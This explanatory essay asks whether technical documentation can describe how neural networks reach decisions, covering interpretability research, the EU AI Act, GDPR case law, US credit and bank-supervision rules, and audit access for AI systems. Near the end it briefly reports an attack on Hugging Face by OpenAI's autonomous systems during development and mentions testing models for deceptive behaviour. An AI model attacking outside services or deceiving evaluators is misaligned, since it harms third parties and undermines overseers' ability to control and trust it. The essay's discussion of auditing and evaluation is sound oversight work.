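# Can technical documentation describe how a neural network reaches its decisions?

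## What it means to describe how a neural network decides

Technical documentation is the file that the provider of an AI system (the company that develops it and places it on the market) keeps to prove to authorities that the system meets legal requirements. Laws and supervisory guidance call for the file to cover the system's logic, meaning how it turns inputs into outputs. For most software this is tedious but not difficult, because somebody had to write the logic down to build it. With a neural network, engineers write a program that produces the decision procedure, but nobody writes the procedure itself.

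### A scorecard documents itself

Credit scoring offers a clear comparison. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes it as a statistical technology for quantifying the risk that a borrower poses. The traditional tool is the scorecard, a table that assigns points to each range of each input. An income above some level, for example, earns more points than an income below it. A clerk adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off.

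Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built one from the records of 10,459 people who had asked for a credit line against their home. It uses 16 variables. A total of 500 stands for odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower pays, and every further 20 points double the odds:

$$\text{score} = 500 + 20 \log_2\left(\frac{\text{odds}}{50}\right)$$

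So a score of 540 points means odds of 200 to 1. Anyone with the table and the cut-off can reproduce every decision this scorecard makes. The lender can also tell a refused customer why, because the score is a sum and each part's contribution is known. Bücker and colleagues give this as one reason why lenders have stayed with such models.

Statistical methods usually set the points in a scorecard, so being learned from data isn't quite what separates a neural network from a scorecard. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) uses an optimiser to choose the coefficients from small whole numbers, such as those from −5 to 5. The resulting scorecard is easy to document because it is short and each number means the same thing for every applicant. Its shortness also leaves room for human judgement. Bücker and colleagues merged two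 bands of the variable "months since the last missed payment" by hand, because the default rate had to move in a single direction as the months increased. The documentation can record the reason for a choice like that.

### Forty-one numbers that do not read like a scorecard

Now let a small neural network do the same job. It scores loan applications from three inputs: income, debt and postcode, with the postcode coded as a single number for the area. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between them is a weight. In the loan network each neuron multiplies the three inputs by its weights, adds a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

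$$h_j = \max(0,\; w_{j1}\cdot\text{income} + w_{j2}\cdot\text{debt} + w_{j3}\cdot\text{postcode} + b_j)$$

The final score is a weighted sum of these values plus one more constant. With a single layer of eight neurons, the network has 41 adjustable numbers.

The network's numbers start out random, and training sets them. A program runs past loans through the network, compares each score with what the borrower later did, slightly adjusts every number to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The engineers choose the layout (the architecture), the past loans (the data) and the measure of error (the objective). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

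After training, the weights are fixed and are the same for every applicant. The values $h_1$ to $h_8$ are activations, numbers the network computes anew as it processes each applicant's input.

The network has only 41 numbers, fewer than many scorecards, but it may not assign a fixed number of points to debt. Suppose training has produced a neuron that computes max(0, debt − 0.5 × income), in thousands. For an applicant who earns 40 and owes 10, the total is −10, so the neuron outputs zero, and another thousand of debt would not change that. For one who earns 40 and owes 30, the total is 10, and each additional thousand of debt raises the output by 1. If the neuron also has a weight on postcode, the level of debt at which it switches on varies by area. With eight such neurons and three inputs, the network can switch between as many as 93 different linear formulas, depending on the applicant.

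A patient analyst could still tabulate all 93. That option disappears with a language model that screens job applications. Such a system takes a job advertisement and a CV, outputs a recommendation to invite or reject, and on request writes a short reason. Its weights typically number in the billions. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into small pieces (tokens) and keeps a long list of activations for each one. Every layer adds something to that list:

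$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, so the activations at "manager" can reflect the word "assistant" before it. The MLP part consists of neurons much like those in the loan network and works on each position separately.

### Why single neurons rarely have one meaning

The obvious way to make sense of so many activations is to label each neuron with what it tracks, such as years of experience or gaps in employment. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern in the activations that stands for something people can name. Feature attribution methods use the same word for an input variable, so "input" is the safer word for that. If every feature had its own neuron, a very long list of neurons and their labels would document the screening model.

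Individual neurons mostly don't correspond to single concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments with small networks trained on artificial data. When all five features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own direction, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network represented more features than it had dimensions, which caused some interference between them.

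A small example shows why this tradeoff is a good one. Two neurons span a plane, which can hold three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activations onto an arrow gives the reading for that feature. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero, as the loan network's neurons do, gives exactly the right answer. If the first two features are both present at that strength, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both come out at half strength. These errors are rare if the features seldom occur together. But the first neuron, which lies along the first arrow, takes a nonzero value whenever any one of the three features is present alone, so it does not represent any single feature.

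Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work showing that neurons can acquire several meanings even when the network has enough neurons to represent each meaning separately. Whatever the cause, a line of documentation like "neuron 2,041 detects employment gaps" is probably incomplete and may be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report the same difficulty with attention heads, the larger units that make up the attention part of a transformer.

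### Design, behaviour and internal computation

"How the system decides" can therefore refer to different things. A design-level description covers what the engineers built and how they trained it: one layer of eight neurons, trained on these loans from these years to predict default. All of this information comes from the provider's own records. The description can also be short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code without much trouble.

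A network's behaviour is which outputs follow from which inputs, and the provider can measure this. It can hold income and debt fixed, vary the postcode, and record how the score changes. With only three inputs, a fine grid of test values covers nearly every possible case. Nobody can cover the possible CVs this way, so any test of the screening model uses only a sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict performance afterwards.

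Networks that behave the same way can also compute differently, as Barez and colleagues stress. Suppose income and postcode are correlated in the lender's records. One loan network might rely on income and another on postcode, and the two could make the same decision on every applicant in the test file. But they would make different decisions on a well-paid applicant from a poor area.

The third level is internal computation, what happens between input and output. A provider holds every weight and can record every activation, which Lillicrap and Kording grant amounts to a complete description of the network. Yet they observe that neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights. They attribute this to the difficulty of compressing what the network does into a short description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable noughts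 and crosses, but no known short set of rules does the same for Go, and any short list leaves out a good deal that matters. A network trained on a complicated world may have no summary that is both brief enough to read and accurate enough to work.

They offered this as a conjecture in 2019. Research on network internals has grown enormously since, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls the inner workings of models "poorly understood". Sharkey and colleagues propose testing understanding by whether knowledge of the mechanisms lets people predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. A printout of the weights helps with prediction only by letting someone run the network again, which is behavioural testing.

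The third level can be contested even when analysts have nearly everything in their favour, as the case of networks trained to do modular addition shows most clearly. These networks add two whole numbers and wrap around at 59, the way a clock wraps around at 12. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, the right answers are known, and anyone can download the trained weights. Nanda and colleagues had found that such a network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles, a procedure later called Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a slightly different architecture instead averages the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in.

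Their evidence came from the strength of the network's preference for each candidate answer $c$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, and a frequency $w$, the two procedures predict

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor lowers the Pizza network's confidence in its answer for some distances between $a$ and $b$. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second architecture, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. They concluded that the two architectures had learned different algorithms.

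In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure. By December, much the same group had examined trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, studying whole groups of neurons at once instead of single ones (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In the supposed Clock network, the neurons formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Both networks also showed the dependence on the distance between $a$ and $b$ that Zhong and colleagues had taken as the mark of Pizza. On this account, Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

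Part of the disagreement is about how detailed a description should be, and two analysts can differ on that without either being wrong. But whether a downloaded network runs the Clock procedure is a question of fact, and competent people with access to all its weights have answered it differently. The screening model is many orders of magnitude larger, and nobody has a formula for the correct assessment of a CV.

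### Faithful is not the same as convincing

A description of a network's internal computation can sound right and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

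Suppose the screening model rejects a candidate and gives lack of team leadership experience as the reason. The recruiter checks the CV, finds no such experience, and accepts the explanation. The recruiter now knows that the reason is true of the candidate and sensible for the job, but not whether it played any part in the computation. The model might have rejected the same CV with ten years of leadership added. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. That seems right, since people are more likely to question an explanation that looks odd.

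People also can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if they understood the model well enough to do that, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. For example, a tool could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool than without it, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, yet every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

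What remains is indirect testing. One common check deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and looks at whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such proxies rest on different assumptions, that their verdicts can vary between tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is still an open problem. A scorecard escapes most of this, because the arithmetic in the file is the arithmetic that runs. (The story about *why* a low income costs 20 points is another matter.)

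Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation of a neural network is a "unicorn", because anything simpler than the model loses some information. They ask instead for an account of how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and kind of input. If tests found that an explanation method tracks the loan network closely for applicants with small debts but poorly for those near the cut-off, the network's file would report that difference rather than certify the explanations as faithful.

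## What laws and supervisors ask to be written down

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a file for each high-risk system and lists what it must contain. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. Annex III of the Act includes creditworthiness assessment and recruitment, so the loan network and the screening model would normally both need a file. The provider must write the file before placing the system on the market, keep it up to date, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years.

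Providers do not have to comply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

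A system on the market before its date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't obvious what counts as a design change in a neural network. Retraining the screening model on new CVs could change how it treats every applicant without changing its architecture or objective.

### The clauses and the level each one needs

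The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the full list of contents, which has nine points. The 2026 amendment did not change the list. Much of it is routine, such as software versions, hardware, cybersecurity measures and signed test reports. The following provisions concern how a system decides.

| Provision | What the provider or deployer must supply | Level of description |
|---|---|---|
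| Annex IV, point 2(b) | General logic, design choices, what the system optimises for | Design, on the most natural reading |
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | "Relevance of the different parameters" | Depends on what a parameter is |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | Assessment of the measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Behaviour |
| Annex IV, point 3 | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Behaviour |
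| Article 11 | A file that lets authorities assess compliance | Whatever the other requirements need |
| Article 13 | Instructions that let deployers interpret and use the output | Behaviour, plus any explanation tools |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Means for human overseers to interpret the output correctly | Behaviour |
| Article 86 | An explanation to a person whom a decision harms | Behaviour in a single case |

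Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (European Commission's *Article 13* page, current to 27 July 2026). The instructions for use must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". That seems to let a provider with no explanation tool omit this description.

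However, the instructions have to be correct as well as clear. If the screening model's written reasons don't reflect why it rejects people, instructions that present them as explanations are wrong, and the provider would have done better to offer no explanations.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available" (SpringLex, *Article 14 Human oversight*). Interpreting an output is a smaller task than explaining it. A loan officer interprets a scorecard's 540 points correctly by knowing that they mean odds of 200 to 1. A provider can supply the same kind of conversion for the loan network by comparing past scores with what borrowers later did, without examining the network's internals.

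Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Those elements may include more than the model's output, since a recruiter, for example, may have used its recommendation as one input among several.

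BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a stronger purpose, which is to let people effectively challenge decisions. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, campaigned for the article. An applicant who is told only that a model had a role in a rejection can hardly challenge it. The deployer has to answer requests for explanations, but it usually knows only what the provider has passed on.

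It is unclear whether a rejected applicant can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, and the amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which do not include this article, so the right already applies. But it applies to high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to December 2027.

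### Two readings of "general logic"

The most important wording is in point 2(b), which covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". On a modest reading, the provider only has to describe the architecture, objective, data and tested behaviour in the file. For the loan network, that might take a few pages, including error rates for each group of applicants. On a demanding reading, the provider must also explain how the trained system reaches its decisions, which for the screening model would mean the steps that lead from a CV to a rejection.

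The surrounding words support the modest reading. Point 2(b) lists the general logic as part of the "design specifications", next to the key design choices and what the system is "designed to optimise for". Engineers do not specify what a trained network computes. Recital 71, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also supports this reading, because it describes the file's purpose as giving comprehensible information on how providers developed a system and how it performs, which means its design and behaviour.

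Some of the wording does suggest a broader requirement. Point 2(b) mentions the logic of both the system and the algorithms, so if the algorithms are the training procedure, the logic of the system should be something more, though it could simply be the software around the model. Point 3 requires detailed information about the system's "functioning", although the items that follow mostly concern performance and oversight.

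A better argument for the demanding reading comes from Article 11, which requires the file to give authorities the information they need to assess whether the system meets the Act's other requirements. Test results may not be enough for that. Suppose an authority wants to know whether the lender's system penalises people for where they live. The results may not show this, because a network that relies on postcode can give the same answers on every test case as one that relies on income. Better tests, such as changing only the postcode, might reveal it. But where tests cannot show whether a requirement is met, the authority has a reason under Article 11 to ask for more.

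Taken literally, though, the demanding reading would bar every large neural network from high-risk uses, since nobody can yet write the account it requires. Legislators don't appear to have wanted that. In the 2026 regulation, the European Union added a list of technology codes for notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. The list includes generative AI systems and agentic AI, which would make little sense if such systems could never pass the assessment.

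A provider that tries to satisfy the demanding reading anyway also risks a fine. Under the same regulation, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some of these systems, can fine companies that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A confident account of the screening model's internal steps could be all three. A file that claims less can also be incomplete, but its author can check each statement in it.

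So the modest reading of "general logic" is the better one. "The relevance of the different parameters" is harder to interpret, because "parameters" has several meanings. Machine-learning engineers use the word for the weights, and so does the Act elsewhere. The definitions attached to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* page describe training data as used for "fitting its learnable parameters". With that meaning, the provider of the screening model would have to describe the relevance of billions of individual numbers, which is hopeless. The phrase comes straight after the system's objective, so it might instead refer to the terms of that objective, such as how heavily the developers penalised a wrong rejection compared with a wrong invitation. It might also refer to the model's inputs.

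### How Spain's supervisor fills in the form

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), interprets them as the inputs. Its guideline of 10 December 2025 goes through Annex IV point by point and suggests what to write. AESIA offers this non-binding guideline as help until the European standards arrive.

For the general logic, AESIA asks the provider to connect the specifications to the system's purpose, justify the chosen performance metrics and their ranges, and give the expected processing time. It also asks for the assumptions behind the design. In its example, the developers of a system for deciding promotions assume that they can judge written comments by counting positive words such as "good" and "efficient". Recording that assumption would help an auditor, who could easily challenge it. The provider can supply all of this design-level information without looking inside a trained model.

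Under the guideline, providers should describe the importance of each parameter and its relationship to the objective. The example is a neural network that controls an insulin pump. Its provider explains that it selected blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar as the most significant inputs for the patient's immediate needs, and left out blood oxygen because it is hard to measure accurately. This explanation gives a good reason for the developers' choice of inputs, but it does not show that the trained network uses pulse much, or at all.

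Even if providers measured importance in the trained system, a single figure for each input would often mislead, because an extra thousand in debt can change the loan network's output for one applicant but not for another. The screening model has no fixed list of inputs to rank, because each CV is a different text.

AESIA comes closer to the demanding reading when it covers human oversight. It asks for the elements that the system takes into account in its decisions, its typical failures and their causes, and examples of cases in which it can make disparate decisions. A provider can collect failures and examples by testing, but it may not be able to find the causes, and the guideline doesn't explain how to do so.

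No harmonised standard resolved the question before legislators moved the dates. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The law firm Cobalt, writing about the postponement, described both the standards and the Commission's guidelines on applying the Act as still in development. The European Union did set one deadline, 1 August 2027, for guidelines on how the Act fits together with existing product laws, but these may not cover the meaning of "general logic".

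Many providers will also depend on another company for information about their systems. A company that builds a screening product on another firm's language model did not choose the model's architecture or training data. The amended Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs for compliance, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Current methods explain little of a model's internal computation, so the provider may get a good description of the model's design but little else.

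### "The logic involved" in data protection law

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted a similar phrase in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

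The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so an explanation that merely fits the outcome is not enough. The Court also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the duty, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. It suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

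Suppose the loan network refuses an applicant who earns 40 thousand and owes 30 thousand, solely because the neuron that computes max(0, debt − 0.5 × income) outputs 10, above its limit of 5. A debt of 25 thousand or an income of 50 thousand would have brought the output down to the limit. A clerk could find both alternatives by running the network again with altered figures, without looking at its weights, but would still have to choose which to tell the applicant, or whether to tell both.

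The judgment therefore gives some support to the modest reading of the AI Act, though only by analogy. It concerns what a company owes to an individual, who needs something short, whereas an authority can work through a long technical file. The Court recognised this difference. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The judgment does not suggest that a description for experts has to be simple. The description must still be true, and anyone with access to the model can check whether a statement about altered inputs is.

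### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had a narrower duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or notify them of their right to ask for them. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

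The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons, and they assume something like a scorecard. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who passed at or slightly above the cut-off, and report the largest shortfalls. If an applicant got 20 points for income where those people averaged 45, and 60 points for debt where they averaged 65, then income is the main reason. The lender doesn't have to explain why income counts or in which direction. This calculation can't be applied directly to the loan network, because the network doesn't award points for each input. The lender first has to divide the score among the inputs by some other method, and the result can depend on the method.

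In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a circular on complex algorithms that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so its circulars are an uncertain basis for compliance. But the duty to explain a refusal comes from the statute itself, which accepts a statement of reasons only if it gives the specific reasons.

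This requirement is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, since the lender must name the specific factors that actually led to the decision in every case. But it covers much less, because a short list of factors leaves out how the model combined them. A lender could comply fully and still be unable to describe the internal computation behind any of its decisions.

### What bank supervisors expect

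Bank supervisors want banks to understand their models well enough to catch mistakes, because a bank that relies on a bad model can lose a great deal of money. For fifteen years the main American text was SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The agencies expected banks to document a model in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. They also expected good documentation of the model's underlying design, theory and logic.

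This guidance was written with statistical models in mind, and it was reasonable for them, since a newcomer can learn how a scorecard operates by reading its file. For a deep neural network, the same sentence sets a requirement close to the demanding reading of the AI Act.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the letter on 17 April 2026 and dropped the expectation about newcomers. Its section on documentation is two sentences long. They describe adequate documentation as helping to support risk management, for example by keeping operations going and by tracking recommendations and exceptions, so a bank could satisfy them with a good maintenance log.

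The new text also changes the treatment of "conceptual soundness", which banks establish during validation, the process of checking that a model works as it should. Validators still assess and document a model's design, including the main modelling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data. But the new text accepts that evaluating a model's theoretical construction suits some models better than others. For the rest, it suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This is sensible, since a trained network isn't built on a theory of borrowers that validators could evaluate. It also means that a bank can now use a measurement, or a comparison with another model, where it used to give an explanation.

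The guidance doesn't define an interpretability measure, and sources disagree on what interpretability means. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) define interpretability as the extent to which people can understand a model's inner workings, while explainability concerns why it produced a given output. They note that the American standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. A bank might therefore report either which inputs affected the loan network's score or an analysis of its neurons, and call either one an interpretability measure.

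SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers the loan network but not a language model that reads loan applications and writes assessments. The bank's own risk management has to decide on the controls for such tools. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

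Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, by contrast, expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The definition is in guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published in final form in September 2025 and which takes effect on 1 May 2027. In the 2023 draft, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it, the supervisor expected validation to ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model. From 2027, a bank operating in both Canada and the United States may need a fuller account of the same language model in Canada.

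Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six sets of guidance from five countries, including SR 11-7 and the Canadian draft. Only a couple mention explainability by name. The authors find the idea implied almost everywhere else, however: in the demand that boards understand the models well enough to challenge them, that the file set out a model's theory and logic, that independent validators judge whether it is sound, and that business staff question results that don't make sense. None of these people can do the job properly with a model that nobody understands. The authors conclude that complex AI models would have difficulty meeting such provisions, and that a strict requirement to explain how a model arrived at an outcome may be unworkable for deep neural networks. (They would relax the guidance in exchange for safeguards.)

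This problem is worse when banks buy their models from other companies. In a British survey that the paper cites, half of the financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, because other companies had supplied the models. When a vendor withheld details, SR 11-7 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and on comparisons with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. It treats an outside model that the firm doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose, a rule that would exclude all language models if applied strictly.

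Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that supervisors end up pressing hardest for understanding where banks are least able to provide it. This happens because supervisors ask for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and complexity is one of the things that raises a model's risk rating.

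## What auditors need before they can rely on a description

For most high-risk systems, the company that wrote the technical documentation also does the first required check of it. Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers of nearly all Annex III systems, including those for credit and recruitment, use a procedure called internal control. The provider examines its own file, confirms that the system meets the requirements and signs a declaration, without needing an outside body to agree. Some biometric systems and AI in many medical devices do need assessment by an outside body, called a notified body.

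Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, may read the file later, perhaps after a rejected applicant complains. At a bank, validators and internal auditors read it too. Outside evaluators also study the most capable language models, by agreement with the companies that build them.

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that carries it out. If a product team checks its own work, "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better name than "audit". Internal staff tend to be the least independent auditors, but they have the great advantage of seeing everything. The lender's own auditor can retrain the loan network without postcode in minutes, while an authority starts with a file.

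### Five audit questions

All these readers want to know much the same things about a system that makes decisions.

| Audit question | Loan network | Screening model |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system built to do? | Predict default; the lender's training records show how | Recommend whom to invite; another firm may hold the records of the underlying language model |
| How well does it perform, and for whom? | Compare scores with later repayments, group by group | Compare recommendations with recruiters' judgements, group by group |
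| Which inputs counted in a decision? | Change income, debt or postcode and run the network again | Delete or rewrite parts of the CV; there are too many combinations to try them all |
| By what internal steps did the system reach it? | Write out the formula that applied to this applicant | Nobody can yet give a complete account |
| Is a forbidden factor or objective absent? | Check the weights on postcode | No single weight stands for age or sex, and the CV hints at both |

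Even the lender's error rates describe only part of the population that the network scores. The lender finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have.

Knowing which change in the inputs would change a decision doesn't show auditors the network's internal steps. If another 10,000 of income would turn a refusal into an approval, the network might have compared income with debt or checked income against a separate minimum.

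An auditor has to be able to reconstruct a past decision to answer any of these questions about it. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes companies that log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the thresholds or the later processing. If the screening company's supplier updated its model in June, it may be impossible to reproduce a rejection from May.

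Evaluators of frontier models ask for much more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what the nonprofit's staff will be able to examine: several models and their raw written reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and the documents setting out the case that the models are safe. Some evaluators also want to talk to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, says employees "tell you what you're missing."

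### What makes an answer usable as evidence

An auditor can rely on an answer only if another competent analyst can repeat the work behind it. For the loan network, that means keeping the exact weights, the test applicants and the code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, made a similar point about frontier models, saying that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

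The answer must also state its scope. Diakopoulos asks auditors to be clear about which questions they asked, which thresholds they used and where their data fall short. For example, an auditor might report that changing the postcode altered none of 2,000 decisions on applicants from 2025. Someone else can check that claim and, if necessary, extend it to other applicants. The same test doesn't support the much broader claim that the network does not use postcode.

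The result of an explanation method is hard to interpret without knowing the method's error rate, and measuring that rate requires cases where the right answer is known. An auditor could train 20 copies of the loan network to rely on postcode and 20 not to. If the method flags 18 of the first group and one of the second, it misses about 10% of the networks that use postcode and raises a false alarm on 5% of those that don't. These figures are rough with so few networks, and they apply only if the deliberately trained reliance on postcode resembles the kind that ordinary training produces.

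Finally, the provider must be able to fail the test. If the lender tries six methods and files the one that gives postcode the least weight, the result was bound to favour the lender. Setting the claim, the method and the threshold beforehand prevents this. Cotra observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't generally make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

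Reviewers can still disagree with a company on some points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that an early warning threshold had already been crossed.

### Levels of access

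An auditor can answer more or fewer of the five questions depending on what the provider lets them see. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use a five-level scale of access from earlier work by Casper and colleagues.

- **Behavioural:** the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. They can change an applicant's postcode and watch the score.
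- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor also reads documents, such as a description of the architecture or a summary of the training data. These can explain why the lender included postcode.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor gets partial access to the internals, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure environment. They can record the eight neurons' activations and see which ones respond to the area.
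- **White-box:** the auditor has the full weights, the training data and the training process. They can read all 41 numbers, or retrain the network without postcode.
- **State-embedded:** a government body examines the system under its own legal powers, as in China.

Ranking documents and weights on a single scale is a little misleading, because neither can replace the other. An auditor with every weight of the screening model would still need documents to learn why its developers chose certain CVs for training and what the system was built to do.

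The AI Act allows deeper access only as a last resort. Annex VII lets a notified body ask for the trained model and its relevant parameters once other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Article 74 sets a similar condition for market surveillance authorities that want the source code. Source code may not help much with a neural network, since the program that trains the loan network doesn't contain the parameters that training produced.

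The timing of the auditor's access also matters. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model can't reveal what happened during its development. It cites an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems that occurred well before the final version, which is what outside evaluators usually test.

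### How wide is the audit gap?

Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as how far the access that independent verifiers can routinely get, $V$, falls short of the access that a law's accepted evidence assumes, $A$. They coded 21 instruments, including binding laws, voluntary codes, company frameworks and a vetoed Californian bill, SB 1047, as green, amber or red. Green means that verifiers have enough access, amber that special access arrangements could close the gap, and red that verifiers lack the necessary access or tools at scale.

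Their full table has three red entries: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's law on frontier models (SB 53) and SB 1047. Sixteen are amber. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit, falls between green and amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. (Seth and Sankarapu write of four red entries, apparently because they count SB 1047 twice.)

The colours depend heavily on judgement. Instruments that need only behavioural access should be green under the definition, because verifiers already have that access, but the table marks several of them amber, including NIST's risk management framework. SB 53 and the AI Act's Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, have the same access code but different colours. The entry for the United Arab Emirates has a colour but no access code.

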